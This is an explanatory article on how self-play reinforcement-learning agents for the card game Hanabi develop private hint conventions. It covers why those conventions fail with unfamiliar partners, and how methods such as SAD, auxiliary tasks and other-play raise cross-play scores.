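# Private Conventions in Self-Play Hanabi Agents and Coordination with Human Partners

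## What is Hanabi, and why do its players need signals beyond the rules?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Antoine Bauza designed it, and it won the Spiel des Jahres, Germany's game-of-the-year award, in 2013. The players share one score and build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 up to 5. Because players cannot look at their own hands, they depend on teammates to find out what they can safely play, and the rules severely limit how much help teammates can give.

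AI researchers use Hanabi to study cooperation between partners who have never met. A program that learns the game by playing with copies of itself can come close to the maximum of 25 points and still fail with a stranger, often because the two attach different meanings to the same hint. This can happen because players have a limited supply of hints, and each hint conveys little by itself.

### Rules and scoring

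Much of the research uses the two-player game. The deck has 50 cards, ten in each of five colours: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing outward, so only the partner can see them. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A played card joins its colour's stack if it is next in sequence. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Discarding a card regains one hint token, though a team that already has all eight may not discard. To give a hint, the player spends a token, names one colour or one rank, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. At least one card must match. The partner also learns that none of the remaining cards has that colour or rank. After a play or a discard the player draws a replacement, and completing a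 stack with its 5 returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card.

Some mistakes are permanent. If both green 2s end up in the discard pile, the team can't play any higher green card and loses four points.

The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, but researchers disagree about what happens after the third failed play. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls the two rules strict and partial scoring. A team with 18 cards on the stacks at its third failed play gets 0 under strict scoring and 18 under partial scoring. The game's published rules use strict scoring, as does *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed Hanabi as a standard test problem for AI. Much of the earlier research used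 partial scoring. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) also used it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, because they thought it better suited partners meeting for the first time. The choice matters little for a team whose members understand each other, because such a team rarely reaches three failed plays. Bard and colleagues found that it matters considerably for teams of strangers, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers score failed games the same way.

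### Grounded information and convention

Suppose that on the first turn Alice names green and points to one of Bob's cards. Bob now knows that this card is green and that his other four are not. If he sees no green card in Alice's hand, his card could be any of the ten green cards. Three of those are 1s, the only cards playable at the start, so the chance that his card is playable is 30%. This is grounded information, which Bob can deduce from the rules, the literal hint and the cards he can see, regardless of why Alice gave the hint.

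Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable. Then Bob's 30% becomes a certainty, and he can play the card at once. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a green hint of this kind to distinguish between what a player knows from the rules alone and what he knows by agreement. Such an agreement is a convention, a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond what the rules guarantee. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) adopts his 1969 account, in which a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with other possible solutions. Alice and Bob could equally have agreed that a colour hint means "keep this card", because the rules of Hanabi don't favour either reading.

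Conventions can also build on other conventions. Once a green hint means that a card is playable, Bob's partner will notice if he doesn't play it, and a practised pair could use the delay to signal that something else is more urgent.

Signals beyond the rules are worth the trouble because hint tokens are scarce. Bard and colleagues worked out the largest number of hints that a team can give. In a two-player game, the players still hold ten cards when the deck runs out, so forty have left their hands. A team that plays all 25 cards it needs can play at most two of them on its final turns, so 23 of the forty were played and 17 were discarded. Each discard returns a token, as do four of the five completed stacks (the fifth ends the game). With the opening eight tokens, that makes 29 hints for a team trying to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank.

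The comparison is rough, since one hint can cover several cards and a player doesn't always need both facts. At the start of the game, "these are 1s" is enough. But the team must also spend tokens on warnings about cards that nobody should discard, and the rules don't let players discuss the cards without spending tokens. Alice would need two tokens to tell Bob both that his card is green and that it is a 1, but only one with the convention. Board Game Arena, a website where people play Hanabi online, makes the same point in its advice to players. It says that the tokens cannot cover every card, so the team must agree on interpretations, and that games go badly when teammates' interpretations differ widely.

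### How people agree

Players seem to reach some of this agreement with almost no effort. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners in their first game point out playable cards, and confidently play cards they can only partly identify, reasoning that a teammate probably wouldn't have used a token otherwise. This is an informal observation, but it fits what players report. Regulars on a site or in a circle of friends gradually develop shared habits. *An Exercise in Rational Cooperation and Communication* describes this as an anonymous crowd finding Schelling points, options that people choose without discussion because they stand out. However, loose habits help only to a limited extent. In *the depth of hanabi* (2023), a player recalls a period when the website kept track of every hint, so players didn't have to remember them, but the group's games were still mostly guesswork and rarely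 ended in a perfect score.

The H-Group, a community that plays on hanab.live, instead wrote all its conventions down. According to H-Group's *About*, the group dates to February 2016, and its members agree on a set of conventions before each game. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* asks newcomers to study for an hour and compares playing without that study to people searching for one another in a dark room with their arms flailing.

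Under H-Group's *The Two Types of Clues*, every hint must mean either "play this card" or "save this card", and a player who can give neither must discard. The receiver tells which type a hint is by the position of the cards it touches. Players discard their oldest unhinted card first, which the group calls the chop. A hint that touches the chop is about the chop, and may be a warning to keep it. Any other hint is about the leftmost newly touched card and normally means "play", since members usually give save hints only to the chop.

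From there the conventions become much stranger. In one move from H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, Alice names the colour of a teammate's 5 that no hint has touched before. If the next player would have to play two or more unhinted cards to make sense of this as a play hint, that player must instead immediately play the second card in line among their own unhinted cards. A newcomer would not guess this rule, and members who know the basic rules may not know it either. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, caution that the H-Group conventions are a collection rather than a single strategy, and that players learn and combine different parts of it, so two H-Group players can still differ in style.

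The group's best-known technique, the finesse, needs three players. In the example from H-Group's *The Finesse*, the red stack has reached 2, Cathy holds the red 4, and Bob's leftmost card is the red 3. Bob doesn't know he has the 3, because no hint has touched his hand. Alice gives Cathy a red hint, which touches only the 4.

Bob can see that Cathy's card isn't playable yet. Unless Alice has made a mistake, somebody must hold the red 3 and be about to play it. Bob sees no hinted red 3 in anyone else's hand. By the group's rule, he first looks for it among his own hinted cards, but he has none. He concludes that it is his leftmost unhinted card and plays that card blind. Cathy had good reason to think that her own card was the red 3. When Bob plays the 3 straight after the red hint, she realises that hers must be the 4 and plays it. Alice has used one token and the team has gained two points,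 one of them from a card Bob had never received a hint about.

If Bob doesn't know the convention and discards instead, Cathy still believes she holds the red 3. She may then play the 4 too early and lose the team a life. The H-Group therefore wants a finessed player to respond immediately, even if that means passing up other useful moves.

A finesse relies partly on inference and partly on an arbitrary choice. Bard and colleagues argue that players could work one out with no established conventions, by asking why a teammate would give such an odd hint. That reasoning can tell Bob that he must have the red 3, but not which of his five cards it is. For that, the team needs an understood position, such as the newest card. A thoughtful stranger might make the same inference but might well choose a different position. Two-player teams have a related move that Fukushima and Puphal call indirect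 reference, in which a hint touches one card and its receiver responds by playing another.

### Policies, self-play and cross-play

A computer agent's conventions are part of its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. Most of the agents in this research learn their policies through reinforcement learning. The agent plays many games, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

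Researchers describe the game itself as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Put simply, several agents act on a common state, each observes only part of it, and all receive the same reward. In Hanabi the state $s_t$ at turn $t$ includes both hands and the order of the deck, and player $i$'s observation $o_t^i$ leaves out that player's own cards. The player's history $\tau^i$ collects these observations and the actions so far, and the policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after that history. For a team of two, the expected return is

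$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $R$ is the shared reward, $a_t$ is the action taken at turn $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. With one point per successful play and $\gamma$ close to 1, $J$ is roughly the average score under partial scoring.

The same notation gives grounded information an exact form. Let $\tau$ be a possible full history of the game, hidden cards included. Hu and colleagues define the grounded belief as

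$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau\mid\tau^i)=\frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t^i\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\prod_t P(o_t^i\mid\tau')}.$$

The formula weights each possible history by how probable it is and how well it accounts for what player $i$ observed. It does not include how likely the partner was to choose one hint over another, and a convention conveys information only through that likelihood.

An agent's self-play score is the return it gets when both seats come from the same training run: $SP(\pi)=J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Cross-play mixes two runs, $A$ and $B$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it as

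$$XP(A,B)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\right),$$

which averages over who sits where. The gap between average self-play and average cross-play shows how far agents depend on arrangements peculiar to their own training. Imagine that run $A$ treats every colour hint as an order to play, while run $B$ uses colour hints to mark cards worth keeping. Each may do well with its own copies. Pair them, and when $B$ names red to protect a red 5, $A$ plays it. The team loses a life and the only red 5 in the deck.

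The two runs usually share all their code and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training. This inter-seed cross-play is easy to run, but agents built by separate teams would differ in more than their seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether it is an adequate substitute by varying details of the code, such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule, in eleven versions of one training method. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within versions and 4.85 between them, which suggests that it is, though they tested this in another game, Yokai, not Hanabi.

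### Two kinds of stranger

Researchers usually use cross-play scores to measure zero-shot coordination, a problem that Hu and colleagues posed in 2020. In this problem, several designers must choose a common learning rule for agents that will meet without any chance to coordinate beforehand. The designers can agree on the training method but not on the strategies it produces, and the agents have no records of each other's play to learn from.

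In ad-hoc teamplay, the players need not share a training method. The partner may be a hand-written program, an agent trained in some other way or a person, and the newcomer may have a chance to learn about the partner by watching or playing. This is closer to how people play with strangers, but it can be an unreasonable test. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) objects that if the partners are simply strong self-play agents, their signals may be so idiosyncratic that few of them are possible to coordinate with. A poor score would then reflect the partner's signals more than the newcomer's ability to coordinate.

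Zero-shot coordination avoids that difficulty but assumes that partners have agreed on a training method, which people have not. Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy first test for agents that will play with people: an agent that cannot work with another run of its own method is unlikely to work with a person. That seems right to me for agents that fail the test, but only for those.

The reverse doesn't hold, because agents from two runs of the same method can coordinate perfectly through signals that no human player would use.

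*The Hanabi Challenge* called from the start for evaluating agents in both self-play and ad-hoc teams. Bard and colleagues based these two settings on how people play. Self-play corresponds to people preparing together, through written guides or long experience with the same partners. People also play quite successfully with partners when they have agreed on little or nothing beforehand, which is the situation ad-hoc teams represent.

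In two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, an agent can look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Any equilibrium will do, because a player who follows one loses nothing if the opponent follows another. In Hanabi, teammates who follow different equilibria may score little or nothing, even if each equilibrium works very well when everyone follows it. A high self-play score is therefore of little use if it depends on teammates following exactly the same policy.

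For the ad-hoc test, they recommended a varied pool of teammates that the agent had never encountered. In each trial, the agent would receive records of ten games its new teammates had played among themselves, play one game with them, and have its memory reset. Each team would be tested over at least 1,000 trials. Their own first experiment was simpler because the learning agents of the time did not use such records. It paired agents from separate training runs, and many teams scored close to zero even though their members did well with their own copies.

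## How does self-play arrive at private signals, and how badly do they fail with strangers?

The agents in those mixed teams had all trained towards the same goal, but that goal has many equally good solutions. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return,

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi^1,\pi^2),$$

and Hu and colleagues note in their other-play paper that complicated games often have several maxima. Suppose a Hanabi team averages 24 points with a code in which a red hint means "play your newest card" and a yellow hint means "discard it". A team that swaps the two colours also averages 24, since the rules treat all colours alike. A code that gives each of the five colours its own meaning has 120 versions of this kind. They all earn the same return, so accidents of training decide between them, such as the network's random starting weights and the moves the agent happened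 to try early on.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a very small example. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in this matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&-2&1\\-2&2&1\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

A pair that trains together earns 2 by always choosing the first action or always choosing the second. If two players from pairs with different habits play together, they get −2. In a large population divided evenly between the two habits, a player averages 0 with a random partner. If everyone chose the third action, they would get 1 with any partner, but a pair that trains together would then earn 1 instead of 2.

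### Two codes for one lamp

Hu and colleagues devised a similarly structured game to test off-belief learning, but in theirs the players can communicate. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, while a barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can turn a lamp on, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for a sure 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can take a sure 0.5 points or guess which pet it is, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

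The lamp costs nothing, so a team that trains together does best by using it as a code. Two opposite codes work equally well:

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lights the lamp for a cat | +10 | −10 |
| Alice lights the lamp for a dog | −10 | +10 |
| Alice removes the barrier | +5 | +5 |

The bottom row assumes that Bob names the pet he sees.

Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play teams separately, then paired the Alice from each run with the Bob from every run. About half the pairs earned 10 points and the rest lost 10, for an average of about 0, which is less than Alice could have earned by ending the game at once. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 with any sensible partner, but a team with a working code would score 5 points less by switching to that strategy.

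A simplified calculation, which ignores the options to stop, shows how a run could settle on one of the codes. If Bob reads the lamp as "on means cat, off means dog" with probability $p$, the team expects $10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$ points when Alice signals by that code and $10-20p$ when she uses the opposite one. An untrained Bob guesses at random, so $p$ is 0.5 and both codes have an expected score of 0. Removing the barrier has a lower expected score at this stage, −5, because Bob hasn't yet learned to name what he sees.

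If chance moves $p$ to 0.55, the first code is worth +1 and the second −1, so training makes Alice favour the first. Bob then finds the lamp on more often for cats than for dogs, and training pushes $p$ higher still. Once $p$ passes 0.75, the code is worth more than the 5 points from removing the barrier. If $p$ had first drifted to 0.45, the same steps would have led to the opposite code. Hu and colleagues similarly describe self-play conventions as forming when each agent adapts to its partner's random biases.

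Hanabi has no separate communication channel, so players signal through hints, plays and discards, which also change the state of the game. Bard and colleagues explain that a partner's response to a hint depends on all the other situations in which the team uses that hint. This makes an established code hard to change. If a red hint means "play", an agent that uses it once to mean "discard" will see its partner play a useless card, even if the team would do just as well after switching together.

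Teams can also get stuck in bad solutions. In the extreme case, nobody signals or reads anything into a hint, so no player gains by starting to communicate alone. Bard and colleagues independently trained 50 two-player teams with the same learning method, the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA), and the same settings. Roughly a third stayed below 15 points and appeared to have stopped improving. Teams from separate runs may therefore differ in skill as well as in conventions.

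### BAD, SAD and SPARTA

Much of the early work on learning agents aimed to raise their self-play scores, which at first trailed those of hand-written programs. Under strict scoring, the best two-player ACHA agent averaged 22.73 after 20 billion turns of experience, while a rule-based program called SmartBot averaged 22.99. One difficulty was that an agent has to try random moves to find good ones, but its partner can infer little from a move that might be random.

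*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) avoided this conflict by changing what the agent randomizes. In its method, BAD, the acting player behaves as if a coordinator who sees only public information had told it which action to take for each hand its partner might hold. These instructions might include "if your partner's newest card is playable, name red; otherwise discard". The player then looks at the partner's actual hand and follows the instruction for it.

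Both players know the instruction, so the move reveals something about the hand. If $f$ is the hand that the acting player sees, $\hat\pi$ the instruction and $u$ the action, the new public belief is

$$P(f\mid u)\propto\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(f)=u\}\,P(f).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the instruction assigns action $u$ to hand $f$, and 0 otherwise. In the example, a red hint rules out every hand whose newest card isn't playable. BAD explores by drawing instructions at random. The players share a random seed, so they always draw the same instruction, and each move remains a reliable signal during exploration.

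Two players can start with about $6.2\times10^{13}$ combinations of hands, far too many to compute exact beliefs, so BAD keeps approximate probabilities for each card. Its best agent averaged 24.17 points under partial scoring and played a perfect game 58.6% of the time. It averaged 23.92 under strict scoring, though Foerster and colleagues hadn't trained it for that rule. They compared how well different kinds of belief predicted the hidden cards, and estimated that about 40% of the information the agents conveyed came through conventions and the rest through literal hints and card counting.

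The Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, reaches a similar goal with much less machinery. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started from Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future return of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate, its greedy action. During training it sometimes takes a random action instead, with probability $\epsilon$. A partner who sees action $u$ and knows this should update as follows:

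$$P(\tau\mid u)\propto\left[(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{u^*(\tau)=u\}+\frac{\epsilon}{|U|}\right]B(\tau).$$

$B(\tau)$ is the partner's earlier belief that the game's full history is $\tau$, $u^*(\tau)$ is the greedy action in that history, and $|U|$ is the number of actions. The second term is the same for every history, so it carries over some of the old belief unchanged and blurs what the move was meant to communicate.

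Random exploration weakens signals for rare situations the most. Suppose a team reserves one hint for a situation that comes up 1% of the time. Without exploration, the hint would make the partner certain that the situation had come up. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the highest rate in Hu and Foerster's training, and 20 possible actions, random choice produces the same hint 0.5% of the time, so a partner who sees it can be only about 65% sure. If the situation came up 30% of the time, the partner could still be about 99% sure.

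SAD addresses this problem by showing the partner two actions during training. One is the action the agent took, which may be random and changes the game as usual. The other is the agent's greedy action, which the partner receives as an extra input even if the agent didn't take it. The partner can then update on what the agent would have done without exploration, and the terms with $\epsilon$ drop out of the formula. After training, exploration stops and the agent always takes the greedy action, so no extra channel is necessary.

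Hu and Foerster first tried this in a two-step game in which players can earn 8 points without communicating and 10 if the first player's move reveals a private card. Over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning averaged about 9.5, and adding the greedy action raised the average to 9.97. In two-player Hanabi, the best of 13 SAD runs scored 24.01 under strict scoring, or 24.08 with an auxiliary task of predicting hidden properties of the cards.

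The greedy input added little in the two-player game, where the best run of ordinary Q-learning in the same implementation reached 23.97. It helped more with five players, where the best SAD run scored 23.01, compared with 21.80 for the best run without the input. A hand-written program already averaged 24.89 with five players, using a code in which each hint tells every teammate something about their own cards. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD may have fallen short because it doesn't deliberately explore different conventions. It makes a signal easier to read once one starts to form, but chance still determines which signal forms.

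SPARTA then added search during play. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) describes it as a Monte Carlo search, which uses random simulations, built on top of SAD's finished policy. In its simpler form, only one player searches. Before each move, that player simulates the available actions across hands it might be holding and chooses the one with the best average result. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that this takes about 4 seconds a move on five processor cores and one graphics card, because it compares only about 20 actions. Planning one move for each player jointly would mean comparing about $20^{20}$ combined policies.

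SPARTA held the two-player record until its developers improved on it slightly with a related method, RL Search, which scored 24.62 according to *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022). There was little room for improvement, since Foerster and colleagues put the best known result for players who cheat by looking at their own cards at 24.9.

None of this work required an agent to understand a stranger, and SPARTA relies especially heavily on a familiar partner. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) explains that SPARTA calculates its beliefs analytically. To do that, it must know which moves the partner's policy would have made with each possible hand. If the partner follows a different policy, the calculation can rule out the hand the player really has.

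### What the learned hints mean

These agents don't write their conventions down, so researchers infer them from records of play. A common method is to count how often each move by one player is followed by each possible reply from the other. The resulting table is only a rough guide to the conventions because it averages over all situations, so it misses signals whose meaning depends on the state of the game.

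Some signals are common enough to identify. When a BAD agent names red or yellow, its partner plays its newest card next in more than 80% of cases. This code is useful because a player usually knows least about the card it has just drawn, and one hint is enough to get it played. After white or blue, the partner discards its newest card more than 25% of the time. Foerster and colleagues found that all their best agents used two colours to mean "play your newest card". They also saw agents attempt to play unplayable cards, apparently accepting the penalty to tell their partner something.

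Agents from different ACHA runs scored similarly but learned quite different codes. Bard and colleagues describe one agent that names a colour to tell its partner that it can probably discard the fourth card, and another that uses different colours to show which card to play. In one of their tables of replies, the partner discards its fourth card between 37% and 45% of the time after a hint of any colour, and plays its fifth card 64% of the time after a hint about 1s.

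In the other-play paper, Hu and colleagues took the SAD agent that did best with other SAD agents and compared its replies with those of its worst partner. One of them names the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other takes this to mean "play your second card". When the first agent tries to get its partner to discard a useless card, the partner may instead play an unplayable card and lose the team a life. If the partner uses the same colour to recommend a play, the first agent discards a card the team may need.

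A fairly good cross-play score can hide this sort of disagreement. Hu and colleagues also trained two separate populations of four agents, mixing partners within each population. The agents scored about 23.4 with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The two populations used colour hints very differently, and their cross-play score stayed fairly high only because they seldom gave colour hints.

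### How far the scores fall

Bard and colleagues paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, which interprets its partner's moves as if they came from another SmartBot. ACHA made moves that SmartBot's code treated as impossible, so the program crashed every time. Simple repairs got the games running, but the teams scored zero.

Agents trained by the same method can do almost as badly. Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play average only to 3.02, so one bad run doesn't explain the failure.

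SAD is a specialized method, but ordinary ones fail too. Forkel and colleagues tested independent PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each player adjusts its own policy and treats its partners as part of the environment. They gave it a small bonus for random action choices, with a weight of 0.01. (Much larger weights give far better cross-play.) They trained four runs for each team size up to four players and five runs for five players:

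| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

The two-player cross-play score is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.89, but the drop in larger teams is too big to be noise. Self-play scores don't reveal this drop, because three- and four-player agents score slightly higher than two-player agents when playing with their own copies, but far lower with strangers.

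Forkel and colleagues' definition of cross-play may partly explain this. They fill each seat with an agent from a different training run, so a two-player team contains one pair of strangers, a four-player team six and a five-player team ten. One misread hint can also spoil the plans of players who understood it. In a milder four-player test, Bard and colleagues added one unfamiliar agent to three copies of another, and scores still fell dramatically.

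### What else changes the cross-play score

Two-player SAD agents sometimes score higher than 2.52 in cross-play. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their seeds, and these averaged 14.12 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues reported an average of 20.99 with partners from other seeds for one of the SAD agents Hu and Foerster had released, but they had picked that agent for its high cross-play score.

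Network design is one plausible reason for the difference, since only the group that scored 2.52 mixed several designs, and agents with different networks may be more likely to settle on different codes. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the mix may not explain all of it. The comparison shows that a method has no single cross-play score, because the result depends on which of its agents researchers pair.

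The auxiliary task makes a much clearer difference. Hu and colleagues trained another 12 SAD agents that also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or not certain to be either. The cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65, and to 21.09 without the worst agent, while the self-play score rose only from 23.97 to 24.09. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to rely on grounded information and to act when they are confident in their predictions. Someone choosing between the two versions by self-play score could easily miss the 15-point difference in play with strangers.

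The evidence on memory is mixed. Bard and colleagues trained another agent, Rainbow, that remembers only the last action. Its separate runs learned nearly the same strategy. They mostly named ranks, usually to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, and gave colour hints a quarter to a third as often as ACHA. Bard and colleagues suspect that an agent with so little memory has fewer strategies available. But Forkel and colleagues found that PPO agents without memory needed a much larger randomness bonus than agents with memory before separate runs became compatible. They suggest that an agent that sees only the latest observation has to pack more meaning into each signal, and so needs more specialized conventions.

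Both explanations could be right, since the two experiments used different learning methods. Rainbow starts with a lot of random play, in which almost every game ends in failure. Bard and colleagues think this may push its early value estimates towards zero in every run, giving all runs much the same starting point. This may not happen with PPO, which learns differently. Rainbow was consistent but played less well, averaging only 20.64 in self-play in its best two-player run.

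The scoring rule also affects these numbers, because strangers so often lose all their lives. Hu and colleagues used partial scoring with human players, but *Off-Belief Learning* scores a lost game as 0 and reports the same 2.52 for the same SAD agents, so that figure probably also counts lost games as 0. If so, the teams often placed more cards than the average score indicates.

Agents that trained separately can still use whatever part of a signaling code they share. Yu and colleagues tested all 900 pairings of 30 agents from three training methods, and measured how often each new partner chose the move that the agent's training partner would have chosen in the same position. Cross-play scores rose almost in a straight line with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 depending on the method. Some link is inevitable, because a partner that always makes the same moves as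 the training partner must earn the self-play score, but scores also rose steadily when the moves matched only part of the time.

Agents trained with the same method may not play much alike. VDN, one of the three methods, is a form of Q-learning that adds the players' value estimates together. VDN agents averaged 7.70 points with other VDN agents, but 9.97 with agents from the other two methods.

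## Can training be stopped from choosing between equivalent signals?

Some disagreements between separately trained agents are only about labels, as when two teams use the same code with red and yellow swapped. Several training methods try to stop agents from depending on such choices. In two-player Hanabi, the most successful method has brought cross-play scores almost level with self-play scores.

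### Which labels are interchangeable?

Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a relabelling that leaves the game's rules and rewards unchanged. A relabelling $\phi$ pairs every state, action and observation with exactly one counterpart. It is a symmetry if the following hold everywhere in the game:

$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))=P(s'\mid s,a)$$
$$R(\phi(s'),\phi(a),\phi(s))=R(s',a,s)$$
$$O(\phi(o)\mid\phi(s),\phi(a),i)=O(o\mid s,a,i)$$

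Here $P$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward, and $O$ is the probability that player $i$ observes $o$. In other words, relabelling both the position and the move relabels the outcomes in the same way, but doesn't change their probabilities or the points scored.

Swapping red and yellow is a symmetry of Hanabi because it leaves the rules unchanged. Each red card becomes the yellow card of the same rank and vice versa, the two stacks change places, and a hint naming red becomes a hint naming yellow. The same holds for all 120 permutations of the five colours, but not for the ranks, because players must play a 1 before a 2.

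A symmetry also turns one policy into another:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a)\mid\phi(\tau))=\pi(a\mid\tau).$$

If $\pi$ names red to mean "play your newest card", exchanging red and yellow produces a policy that names yellow to mean the same thing. A policy breaks a symmetry if the relabelling changes it, and is equivariant if no symmetry changes it. An equivariant agent can still name red to point out a playable red 1, as long as it would name yellow in the same position with the two colours exchanged.

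### The lever game

An agent that refuses to break a symmetry may score below the best possible in self-play. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they earn the amount written on it, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers are marked 1 and one is marked 0.9. The strangers have no other shared labels for the levers.

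A pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine levers worth 1 and earn 1 every time. Two players from different pairs choose the same one of the nine only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. If both pull the lever worth 0.9, they earn 0.9 every time. It is the only lever that a player can single out by its description, because its reward is lower than the others. If all ten levers were worth 1, players from different pairs could expect only 0.1, so lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 raises what they can expect from 0.1 to 0.9.

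Choosing the 0.9 lever by that reasoning works only if the partner has also prepared to meet a stranger. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent preparing for partners trained by self-play should choose among the nine levers that pay 1, because those partners never pull the 0.9 lever.

### Other-play

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds this preparation into training. Self-play maximizes the return of a policy with its usual partner. Other-play maximizes the average return with relabelled versions of that partner:

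$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi}J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $|\Phi|$ is the number of them. In the lever game, a policy that always pulls one particular 1-point lever now earns only 1/9 on average, because the relabelling moves the partner's choice around all nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to change places with, so a policy of pulling it still earns 0.9. In 30 training runs, self-play agents approached 1 point in training and then failed with strangers, while other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings.

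The argument that this is the right objective uses two facts. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score, and combining a fixed symmetry with a random one gives another random symmetry. Together they imply

$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

The right-hand side is the average score of two players who have each received their own random labels. Designers who use the same training method but haven't agreed on labels are in this position. Their method can't favour a policy over its relabelled copies, so each designer is equally likely to end up with any of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than using it too, and that no other common rule would give the pair a higher score. Their proof assumes that other-play has a single best solution, which isn't always true.

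Applying the method to Hanabi requires little change to training. At the start of each training game, the program randomly rearranges the colours for each agent, so a red card might look blue to Alice and green to Bob. When Alice names blue, Bob receives a hint about green that points to the same cards. He can still use the hint's literal content to work out whether a card is playable, because he sees the stacks in his own colours. But if Alice used the five colours as a private code for five different messages, Bob would read a given hint correctly only one time in five.

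Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, with and without the auxiliary task of predicting whether cards are playable. They trained 12 agents of each kind, with the same mix of network designs as before:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
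| SAD + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score about sixfold while barely lowering the self-play score. The auxiliary task alone did slightly better, even though Hu and Foerster hadn't designed it to deal with symmetry. Combining the two reached 22.07 in cross-play, about two points below the self-play score. An agent trained with both also did better than a self-play agent in a small test with people.

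Network design also affected cross-play. The smallest networks trained with SAD and other-play cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but larger ones developed a wider range of strategies and their cross-play scores fell. Relabelling the colours evidently did not remove all the ways in which the agents' strategies could differ.

### What other-play leaves undecided

One of those disagreements shows up in the agents' replies to hints. The best SAD agent with other-play tended to use colour hints to ask its partner to keep a card or to narrow down what a card was before giving a rank hint. Its worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is as private as any that self-play produces, but random relabelling doesn't discourage it because it treats all five colours alike.

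Designers must also know a game's symmetries before they can use other-play. These are obvious in Hanabi but may be hard to find in messier problems, and knowing them may not help enough. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. Other-play agents averaged between 121 and 175 points in self-play, but between −11 and 62 in cross-play.

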